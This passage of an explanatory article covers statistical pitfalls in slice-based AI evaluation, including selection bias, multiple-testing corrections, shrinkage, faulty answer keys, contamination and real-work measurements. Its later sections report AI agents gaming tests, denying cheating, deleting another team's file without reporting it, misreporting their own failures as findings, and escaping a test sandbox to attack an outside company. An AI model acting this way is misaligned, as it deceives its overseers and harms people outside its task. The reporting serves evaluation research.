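The same caution applies to topic slices. Forty items on one topic may come from only four scenarios. If the model tends to pass or fail all the items in a scenario together, the forty items provide little more evidence than four would.

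### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

The calculations so far assume that the tester chose the slice before seeing the results. In practice, people look at a whole profile and notice the lowest score, which is much more likely to be low by chance.

Suppose a test has 20 slices of 50 items each, and a system's true score is 75% on every slice. Each measured score has a standard error of 6.1 points. The lowest of the 20 scores is typically about 1.87 standard errors below the average, or near 64%, which a developer could easily mistake for an 11-point weakness. The system's expected score on 50 new items from that slice is still 75%. If the developer trained the system on that topic before retesting, the training would appear to have worked even if it had no effect.

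The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, when some slices really are weak. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses the mirror image of the problem, in which a developer picks the best-looking of several changes to a model. Adapted to slices, its formula is:

overstatement = (1 − share of the variation that is real) × spread of the measured scores × expected extreme

Suppose the true slice scores vary as much as chance does, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Half the variance in the measured scores is then real, and their standard deviation is about 8.7 points. With 20 slices, the lowest measured score is typically 1.87 standard deviations below the average, at about 59%. By the formula, chance accounts for about 8 points of that shortfall, or half of it, so the slice's true score is about 67%, which is still below average.

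A cutoff creates the same bias. If a tester reports only slices that score below 60%, a slice whose true score is one standard error above the cutoff gets reported about one time in six. When it is reported, its measured score is on average about 1.5 standard errors below its true score.

### Correcting for many tests

The more slices a tester checks, the more likely it is that at least one will score low by chance. Suppose a tester calls a 50-item slice weak if the system gets 31 or fewer items right (62%), which would happen less than 5% of the time if its true score were 75%. If the true score is 75% on all 20 slices, there is still a 44% chance that at least one will be called weak. One remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of slices grows.

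The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 slices is tested at 0.25%. The cutoff falls to 27 correct answers, or 54%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 2%. But the tester also misses more real weaknesses. A slice with a true score of 60% has a 66% chance of scoring at or below the original cutoff, but only a 23% chance of scoring at or below the corrected one.

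The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The tester calculates a *p-value* for each slice, which is the probability of a score at least this low if the slice were not weak, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 slices, the limit is 5% ÷ 20 for the first p-value, twice that for the second, and so on. The tester finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that slice and all those earlier in the list. In this invented example, the other 15 p-values are all above 5%.

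| Slice | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest p-value | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Second | 0.4% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Third | 0.6% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| Fourth | 1.2% | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| Fifth | 3.0% | 0.25% | 1.25% |

The tester would report all five slices without a correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. A developer who plans to investigate each reported slice can tolerate an occasional false alarm and may prefer Benjamini–Hochberg. Someone who wants to state publicly that a product fails on a particular kind of request has more reason to use Bonferroni. Slice Finder limits false discoveries in a related way, while EvalTree applies no correction to its list.

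In one scenario of the water chemistry test, Claude Opus 4.6 got all ten questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got four, although their overall scores were almost identical. If the models were equally good at this scenario, the six questions on which they differed would all favour the same model about 3% of the time. That would pass the usual 5% threshold if this were the only scenario, but there were 21, for which the Bonferroni limit is 0.24%. Zhang and colleagues list this scenario first among those that best separate strong models from weaker ones, but ten questions are too few to show that, especially since a single mistake in setting up the simulation could make a model miss several of them.

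A slice may be weak even when the difference in its score is not statistically significant. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. They found no detectable differences between groups of patients in how often the model missed those who did return. Because the intervals were very wide, they concluded that the groups were too small to show whether the model served them equally well.

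### Checking on new items

If the tester checks a suspected weakness on items that played no part in finding it, the result needs no correction for the other 19 slices, because the new test covers only one. The new items can come from a part of the test set that the tester held back, as in the EvalTree study, or the tester can write or collect more.

Retesting only the lowest-scoring slices also saves work. Measuring all 20 slices to within 5 points would take 20 × 288 = 5,760 items. A tester could instead start with 50 items per slice and then collect 288 new items for each of the three lowest, for a total of 1,864. The first round would miss some moderately weak slices, but the tester would have reliable scores for the three most likely to need attention.

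When evaluators can't collect more items, they can use statistical methods to estimate how much the search exaggerated the result. One approach repeats the search on many random resamples of the data and subtracts the average exaggeration. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) examines a correction of this kind for patient groups found by searching clinical trial data, and reports that it removes most of the bias but leaves an error about as large as the standard error. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections for randomized experiments and finds that the best choice depends on the goal. A method that accurately estimates the effect of the selected option may not be the best one for choosing between options.

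### Pulling small slices towards the overall score

A tester can also make every estimate in the profile more cautious, by an amount that depends on the size of the slice. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*:

estimate = w × slice score + (1 − w) × overall score

w = real variance ÷ (real variance + chance variance)

The chance variance is the square of the slice's standard error. The real variance measures how much the true slice scores differ. To estimate it, the tester averages the squared gaps between the slice scores and the overall score, then subtracts the average chance variance.

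Suppose the overall score is 75% and one slice of 50 items scores 60%. The chance variance is 6.12² = 37.5. If the average squared gap across all the slices is 62.5, the real variance is 62.5 − 37.5 = 25. The weight w is 25 ÷ 62.5 = 0.4, and the slice's estimated score is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 75 = 69%. With 500 items, the estimate would be about 62%, and with only ten it would be 73%. When all the slices are equally strong, the calculated real variance is near zero and every estimate is close to the overall score, so the false 11-point weakness disappears.

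Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a version of this method on language models. They pulled each slice's score towards a prediction based on the model's results for other topics, instead of towards the overall score. They drew small samples from large test sets 1,000 times and compared each estimate with the score on the full set. On multiple-choice tests, the average squared error was 30% lower than for plain slice scores, but on text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, plain slice scores were slightly more accurate. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024. The method does not depend on which model the tester uses, though the gain depends on the size of the slices.

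Shrinkage can hide a real weakness, because it pulls up the score of a small slice that is far weaker than the rest. Herlihy and colleagues reduce this risk by predicting each group's score from its attributes. In their hospital data, a sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. A score based on six patients is almost useless, but the sample has plenty of data on women, older patients and Hispanic patients separately. Their regression adds up an effect for each attribute and an extra term for each combination. A penalty keeps the extra terms near zero unless the evidence for them is strong. For groups of 25 or fewer, the estimates were much closer to the truth than plain group scores.

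The results for IBM's gender classifier in *Gender Shades* show why the extra terms matter. Its error rate was 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, 7.1% for lighter-skinned women and 12.0% for darker-skinned men. Adding the separate effects of gender and skin type would predict 18.8% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.7%. A regression without a term for the combination can't account for that difference.

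Keller and colleagues recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, which, like item response models, estimate the systems' abilities and the items' difficulties together. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of their report, describes a trial on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models' estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. These intervals are trustworthy only if the mixed model's assumptions fit the data, and NIST advises evaluators to state those assumptions.

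### Wrong answer keys

A faulty answer key lowers a slice's score by the same amount whatever the size of the slice. A larger sample averages out only chance errors, and its narrower margin of error makes the score look more reliable than it is.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Fourteen experts examined 100 questions from each subject, tracing them to their original sources where possible. They looked for unclear questions or options, questions with no correct option or several, and wrong answers in the answer key. The paper estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions have a fault.

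The faults were concentrated in a few subjects. Virology had the highest rate, with faults in 57% of the questions checked and a wrong stored answer in about a third. The fault rate was above 20% in logical fallacies and college chemistry, and above 10% in several other subjects, including professional law and formal logic. Many of the errors came from copying. In college chemistry, for example, part of a long question sometimes became option A, which pushed the last option off the list. One econometrics question refers to an equation 16 that it doesn't include.

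Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on MMLU's virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the virology questions without errors. A profile of MMLU scores by subject would therefore have shown an apparent weakness in virology that was mostly due to faulty questions.

Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions changed the models' rankings, but this evidence is weaker. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in virology to joint first. However, only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound. On those, the ten models' scores correspond to between 37 and 40 correct answers, and first place is only one question ahead of fifth.

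Some of the figures for another subject, human sexuality, cannot be right as they stand. GPT-4's score appears to fall from 91% on all questions to 43% on the sound ones. A drop that large is possible only if at least 84% of the questions were faulty, far more than in virology, the subject with the most errors. The two scores may come from different runs, or the marking may have failed to read some answers.

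#### Near the top of the scale

Faulty questions matter more as systems improve. Suppose 6.49% of the questions are faulty and a system matches the answer key on a quarter of those, as it would by guessing among four options.

| Score on sound questions | Score on the whole test | Share of failures due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.4% | 21% |
| 90% | 85.8% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.3% | 72% |

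Nearly three-quarters of the strongest system's apparent failures come from errors in the test. A program that searches those failures for a pattern is therefore likely to pick out the subjects with the worst answer keys.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks and classed nearly half as saturated, which means that the leading models score close to the highest level reached and the test can no longer tell them apart. That share depends on how uncertainty is calculated. The paper treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100, which makes models harder to separate, and most benchmarks changed saturation category when the full number was used. The paper also notes that reliable estimates of the highest achievable score rarely exist, so a plateau at 93% could mean that models have reached their limit or that the remaining 7% of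 the answer key is wrong.

People are still needed to correct answer keys. Gema and colleagues found it difficult to detect faulty questions using language models. Their experts did not always agree on which questions were faulty. Their agreement, measured by *kappa*, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.67 for virology. Statistical models can narrow the search. NIST suggests using their estimates of question difficulty to find suspicious questions, such as an apparently easy one that strong systems keep getting wrong.

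A developer with a weak slice of 50 items can read the dozen or so that the system failed, but should also check some of the passes. A wrong answer key can mark a wrong answer as correct, so reading only the failures will make the corrected score too high. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the others, and suggested that the models had memorized the wrong answers.

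### Wrong labels

Some items in a slice may not belong there, even when every answer is graded correctly. Suppose a system scores 90% on easy items and 50% on hard ones, and a fifth of the items under each label should have the other label. The measured scores are then 82% for "easy" items (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50) and 58% for "hard" ones (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90). The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24, so random labelling errors tend to hide a weakness.

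Systematic labelling errors can create an apparent weakness. If a labeller tends to call long items hard and the system has trouble with long items, the profile will show a weakness on hard items even if difficulty itself has no effect.

Language models can apply labels very consistently. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) had five models from different companies rate the complexity of written decision problems. The models agreed almost perfectly on which problems were simple, moderate or complex, with a kappa of 0.97. But this figure covers only the 44 problems for which all five models returned usable ratings. No human rated these problems, so the models could all be making the same mistake.

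Doleh and colleagues also scored 4,238 problems with a fixed formula based on four theories of complexity, and the scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the number of words. The correlation was still between 0.73 and 0.88 among problems written to the same level of complexity. A low score on the "complex" slice could therefore be an error of measurement, showing only that a system struggles with long texts. Doleh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not cleanly separate complexity from length.

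The boundaries between the bands are another source of error. The formula's complex band starts at 50, but the problems that the researchers had requested as complex averaged 43.5, with a standard deviation of 13.2. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of these problems would receive a lower label.

Agreement between people and language models varies with the kind of label. GPT-4o's ratings closely matched people's in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but even two people rating the same COMPREHEND description barely agreed.

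A difficulty label that is accurate for people may be wrong for an AI system. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, each labelled for difficulty by its writer. NIST's analysis of 22 language models found that these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The typical question labelled as hard for undergraduates was about as difficult for the models as the typical question labelled as expert level. Subject labels were more informative, since chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology ones. A tester who sliced GPQA-Diamond by difficulty label would see similar scores in every slice and might wrongly conclude that difficulty makes no difference, because the labels measure how hard the questions are for people.

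One check is to have a second person or model label the items independently, then recalculate the score using only the items that both labellers place in the slice. If 50 items labelled "multi-threading" score 60%, and the 35 that both labellers accept score 58%, the weakness does not depend on the doubtful labels. If those 35 score 74%, most of the failures came from the 15 items that may not belong in the slice.

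## Do slice scores predict performance in real use?

Suppose a slice of bug-repair tasks has plenty of items, a sound answer key and correct labels, and a model scores 80% on it. A company that maintains its own payroll software still wants to know how many of its bugs the model will fix. The slice score is a good forecast only if three conditions hold:

- the test items resemble the company's bugs in the ways that affect the model;
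- the model did not see the items or their answers in training;
- the marking accepts the same fixes that the company would accept.

Small failures of these conditions add up. If the model scored 80% overall but had memorized a fifth of the items and got all of those right, its score on the rest would be 75% (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 75 = 80). If the company's engineers then rejected three in ten of the fixes that passed the tests, perhaps because the new code was hard to maintain, the model would produce usable fixes for about 53% of the bugs. That still assumes the company's bugs are no harder than the ones in the test.

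### Slices by date

A tester can look for memorized items by slicing a test set by publication date. A model's training data ends at some date, called the *cut-off*, and can't include an item first published after it. If the model does much better on older items than on newer ones, memorization is one possible reason.

LiveCodeBench, the set of programming-contest problems mentioned earlier, is the best-known test of this kind. Its developers kept collecting problems from contest sites and recorded each one's publication date, so that testers could score a model on only the problems published after its cut-off. In 2024 they reported that one of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after the model's release, while its score on problems from the other sites stayed fairly steady. A tester who sliced by date alone would have seen a smaller drop and would not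 have known that it came from one source.

Scores can also drop because the newer items are harder. Testing a second model with a later cut-off helps separate the two explanations. In this invented example, model A's training data ends between the two groups of items, while model B's covers both.

| | Older items | Newer items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Model B | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

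Model B could have seen all the items, so its 10-point drop suggests that the newer ones are harder. The other 10 points of model A's drop are evidence of memorization. This estimate is rough because B may also have memorized the older items better, since they have had more time to spread across the web. The estimate also needs large slices. With 300 older items and 100 newer ones, model A's drop alone has a margin of error of about 11 points.

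If a model's score doesn't drop on problems published after its stated training cut-off, that is weak evidence that it hasn't memorized anything. A new contest problem may be an old one with a different story, and developers often train a model further on material from after that date. An agent with internet access can look up the answer.

Even when a model is proven to have memorized test tasks, its score can still be accurate for some users. A student who asks for help with exercises from a popular textbook benefits if the model has seen them before, so a high score on a slice of textbook tasks may accurately predict how well the model will help that student. The same score would mislead a programmer whose code has never been public.

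#### The end of SWE-bench Verified at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software tasks. It explained that some of the tests rejected correct fixes and that leading models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training.

Faulty tests lower the score and memorized solutions raise it, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 80% overstates or understates performance on new work. The two faults can also combine when a test checks for a detail missing from the task description, such as the exact name of a function. A model that has memorized the original fix will pass where an equally good programmer who hasn't will fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score on such tasks may therefore reflect better memory.

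#### Keeping the items private

Keeping test items private is another way to guard against memorization, but it conflicts with Burnell and colleagues' advice to publish every item and result. Outsiders can't check a private test's answer key or add their own labels. The items are also no longer fully private if a tester sends them to a developer's servers to run the model.

A score gap between public and private items is as ambiguous as one between old and new items, since the private items may be harder. Private tests also don't necessarily stay useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test data private had little effect on whether a benchmark became saturated, while benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better. However, only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so even if privacy halved the risk, the expected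 number of saturated private benchmarks would fall only from two to one. Saturation also differs from memorization, because the leading models may all score highly on a test without having memorized its answers.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Some organizations measure success on real work, which avoids the problem of whether test tasks resemble it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's AI research. It sorts the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents by how long a person would need to do them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share of these tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

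| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work made an even larger difference than its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A research manager who knew only the 46% average would expect too little from agents on monitoring tasks and too much on complex inference tasks.

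These are profiles of real work, but the researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and researchers who learn what agents do well will delegate more of it. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so the rise since March could be due to better models, better delegation or both. Suppose the researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, and the agents' success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code. Raising monitoring from 20% to 40% of the tasks would increase the overall success rate from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents.

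Success rates also depend on how success is judged. According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in OpenAI's previous report, from September, left out uncertain outcomes. If 37 of 100 tasks succeed, 43 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be from 37% to 57%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention, so they would not have counted as successes if agents had been required to work unaided. The rate that includes those tasks is useful to someone who plans to supervise an agent closely, but someone who plans to leave it running overnight needs the lower rate that excludes them.

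Other laboratories use different definitions. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% because it is a share of all the work, weighted by human time and based partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI's results support one prediction from ordinary tests, that success falls as tasks get longer. The drop from 46% to 35% is about as steep as the curves METR fits to its own tasks. But extending OpenAI's October figures along such a curve gives a 50% success rate on tasks of roughly two hours, whereas recent models reach that rate on METR's tests at about a working week. Part of this gap may come from how people measure task length, because researchers who know their own code finish a task sooner than a hired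 professional would, making it look shorter. Marking probably contributes too, since a program can check METR's longer tasks, but in OpenAI's results a researcher has to be able to use the agent's work.

### Epoch's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which tested six models on five categories of task. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements Epoch would expect an employee's work to meet. A model's score is the share of those requirements its work met, and 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task.

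The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% with partial credit. Epoch would have rejected all of their work or sent it back for revision. Scores for the same output can therefore differ by 65 points depending on whether they give partial credit or count only finished work.

The more requirements a rubric has, the less likely a model is to meet them all, just as a program is less likely to pass every test when there are more tests. A model with an 82% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements would meet all of them only about 2% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models mostly satisfy the easier ones, so progress from 65% to 100% may take longer than you'd expect from the score.

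Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A marker who checked only whether the code ran and the report was complete could have missed the mistake.

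Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the test difficult, but it also means the average score understates how well models do Epoch's work.

#### When the index and the work disagree

Epoch's capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the index scores of the two models that led the October round.

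| | Overall index | Software engineering index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | 65% |

GPT-6 Astra scores slightly higher on the overall index, Fable 5.1 scores slightly higher on the software engineering index, and the two models tie on real tasks. A two- or three-point difference on the index did not predict which model would do Epoch's work better.

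The next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, were further apart on real tasks. In the November round, which Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, people marked the work of six models by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on the index. No model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a language model marking the same tasks might have given higher scores.

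The 17-point gap is strong evidence that two models can tie on the index and still differ in practical usefulness, but it is weaker evidence of how they would compare at other employers. With five categories, as in October, two models that tied on four and differed by 85 points on the fifth would have averages 17 points apart. A firm that never does the fifth kind of work would see no difference between them. The results for each category are therefore more useful to other employers than the average, provided each category has enough tasks.

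GPT-6.2 Astra's result does fit a pattern from another test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor had also trailed in that field on Epoch's index. When two tests by different people show the same weakness, an unlucky choice of items is a less likely explanation. But GDPx averages only 19 tasks per field. If each task counts as a pass or a fail, a score of 50% in one field has a margin of error of about 22 points.

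Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect advanced models to be most valuable, such as chip design and biology, and deliberately left out others, including government and real estate. Estate agents therefore have no slice score for their work, which also has zero weight in the overall score.

### Cheating: Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

Slices can also describe an agent's conduct. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. In one scenario, someone asks an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and then finished without filing a report.

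Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists results for 20 models, six of which are in the table. The last column is calculated from the average. For example, an average of 62.8% means the 25 scenario rates add up to 15.7. No scenario's rate can exceed 1, so the agent must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios.

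| Model | Average cheating rate | Fewest scenarios in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

The last two models clearly cheat across many scenarios. For the others, the same average could come from very different patterns. A model with an 8% rate might cheat in 8% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. A company whose agents clear shared storage every night needs to know whether that task is one of the two. Faisal notes that Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment, so the company can look for the environment closest to its own.

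The order at the top of the ranking is less certain than the gap between top and bottom. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of several models above or below it. Scenarios within one environment may provoke the same behaviour, in which case 25 scenarios give less evidence than 25 independent ones would.

#### How a low rate and a bad headline can both be true

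In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The models, tasks and research question all differed from Gray Swan's. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, there is a 55% chance that it will cheat at least once in 100 runs. If a company gave it 1,000 similar tasks a day, it would cheat on about eight of them.

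A rate also counts a trivial shortcut the same as a serious attack. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack had consequences far beyond a wrong test score, and an average over ordinary tasks cannot give the probability of such an event.

#### From one agent to a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggests that an agent's conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. In its 17 experiments, which used six leading models and 20,111 agents, agents could see a record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

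The effect also lasted. When agents got a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In some of the experiments, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, so differences between the tasks can't explain those results. A company that runs agents in teams therefore needs a slice of team tasks, even if a single agent rarely cheats.

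#### What users report

User reports are a partial check on whether the test covers the right kinds of misconduct. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Of these reports, 43.4% involve doing more than the user asked, 17.2% destructive actions, 6.0% reward hacking, 2.4% faking a measurement and 1.2% tampering with tests.

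A test of cheating may cover more of what goes wrong in use than the small share these reports suggest, because their labels don't match Gray Swan's. The agent that deleted another team's file would probably count as destructive in this collection, while Gray Swan counts it as cheating. People are also more likely to notice and post about a deleted file than a falsified test result, which would make cheating look rarer than it is. The reports don't include the number of tasks that went well, so they can't give a failure rate.

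Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that human inspectors and language models can both be unreliable at spotting cheats. The benchmark's tasks include planted cheats that a program can detect. This makes the count of planted cheats more dependable, but an agent may find others in real work.

### Forecast or description?

Supporters of using slice scores as forecasts point out that users have to base their expectations on something, and that the overall score is usually a worse guide. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, ratings of each item's demands predicted success on new benchmarks better than the overall score. Some weaknesses also recur in very different settings. The models Epoch tested did badly on tasks that required judgement, OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new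 evaluations useful.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) argues that a model's conduct in small matters predicts its conduct in large ones. This has some experimental support, since research that Anthropic published in August found that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Gray Swan's own results limit the argument, because a good score on one kind of conduct is a poor guide to another. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, but they cheated more than several OpenAI and Anthropic models.

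Those who think slices describe one test set reply that people found the largest errors only by measuring the work itself. Nobody could have predicted the 17-point gap at Epoch from the near-tie on its index, or the 94% rate in teams from how agents behaved alone. On this view, a slice score records how a model did on certain items under certain conditions, and a claim about any other setting needs its own evidence.

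The evidence suggests that slice scores predict which tasks will be harder much more reliably than they predict success rates. Longer tasks were harder for agents at OpenAI, as they are on METR's tests, but the success rates at OpenAI were far lower. The order of difficulty may also differ in real use, because a change such as adding teammates can affect some models or tasks more than others.

A user can check a forecast's average and its gap between simple and complex tasks against a sample of their own work. Suppose a test predicts 90% success on simple tasks and 60% on complex ones. The user draws 50 recent tasks of each kind, has the model attempt them and marks the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. If the model succeeds at 39 simple tasks (78%) and 23 complex ones (46%), its average is 13 points below the forecast, with a margin of error of about nine, so the test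 overestimated its performance. The gap between simple and complex tasks is 32 points, close to the predicted 30, so the user still has good reason to check complex answers more carefully.

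## Does acting on weak slices improve models and choices?

A developer can use slice scores to train a model on the kinds of task where it scores badly, and a user can use them to give each kind of task to the model that does best on it. Training may raise the score without removing the fault, and the difference between models that the user relies on may be due to chance.

### Repairing a racing car's vision

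Zhu, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *A Scenario-Based Functional Testing Approach to Improving DNN Performance*, repaired the vision network of a self-driving racing car. The network had learned from 644 photos to find the yellow, blue and orange cones that mark the track. On 100 test photos, it scored 90.13% in mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding every cone and penalizes false detections.

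Many of the network's mistakes came from photos taken in poor light or bad weather. The researchers had few such photos, so they used software to alter each test photo in seven ways, which gave them 700 more. A person removed the labels for cones that were no longer visible. The network scored 87.91% on the altered photos.

The researchers then trained the existing network further. They applied the seven alterations to a random 10% of the training photos and included another 10% unaltered so that the network would not lose what it had already learned.

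| Condition | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Bright light | +6.74 |
| Fog | +1.97 |
| Rain | +1.86 |
| Lens flare | +1.39 |
| Darkness | +0.63 |
| Water on the lens | −0.28 |
| Blur from speed | −1.01 |
| Average | +1.61 |

Bright light accounts for 60% of the net gain. The network got slightly worse under two conditions it had just trained on, and when the researchers looked into why, they noticed that it often missed orange cones. Only 65 of the 4,738 cones in the training photos were orange. The researchers made more by recolouring blue cones, then tried five amounts of recoloured photos. The best amount raised the score on orange cones from 50.05% to 65.84%.

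The repair for orange cones is convincing because the fault had a clear cause. The size of the gain is less certain, because Zhu and colleagues used the same 96 orange cones in the test photos to find the fault, choose the best of the five versions and measure the gain. They also don't report results for a network retrained on the same number of ordinary photos, so some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind.

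The weather results are also in doubt because the same software altered both the training and test photos. The network may have learned to cope with artificial glare but not with real sunlight. Testing it on photos taken on a sunny day would settle this.

### Choosing training data by slice

For a language model, the developer also has to work out what kind of training text would help. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) propose a procedure for this in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*. Two language models independently label each item in 16 benchmarks by the information given, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the form of answer required. People settle the disagreements. Slices are based on these labels, so one slice can include items from several benchmarks.

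The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a slice on which the model does badly.
2. Describe the training data that could teach what is missing.
3. Select, reweight, write or filter data to match the description.
4. Train with the new data and keep everything else the same.
5. Score the slices again to see whether the weak one improved.

#### A fault that more data would not have fixed

In the first case, further training improved a model on 15 of 16 benchmarks but lowered its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 47.27% to 25.14%. A developer might have responded by adding reasoning problems to the training data.

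Li and colleagues sliced the results by answer form and found large drops even on multiple-choice questions. When they read the responses to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, they found that 69.25% began with the correct answer, up from 50.39% before the training. But the model often kept writing, and the marking program accepted only 37.34% of the responses that had begun correctly, which left a score of about 26% (0.6925 × 0.3734).

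The cause was a mistake in the training code, which gave the model no practice in predicting the marker that ends a text. Correcting it raised the BBH score to 66.44%. The share of responses that began correctly hardly changed, so the score rose because the model had learned to end its responses, not because it had become better at the questions.

The slice scores helped only a little with this diagnosis. They had fallen for every answer form, so they did not identify the fault, and the researchers found it by reading responses.

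#### A weakness in mathematics

The second case did lead to new training data. Li and colleagues labelled 9,304 mathematics problems with the operations each one needs. The model solved 74% of the problems that needed only arithmetic, but 27% of those that also needed four other operations, such as forming equations and rearranging symbols. Most systems find problems with more steps harder, so this gap alone does not show a special weakness.

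The researchers therefore gave each combination of operations a weakness score:

weakness = reliability × (excess errors + extra loss in pairs + extra loss in triples)

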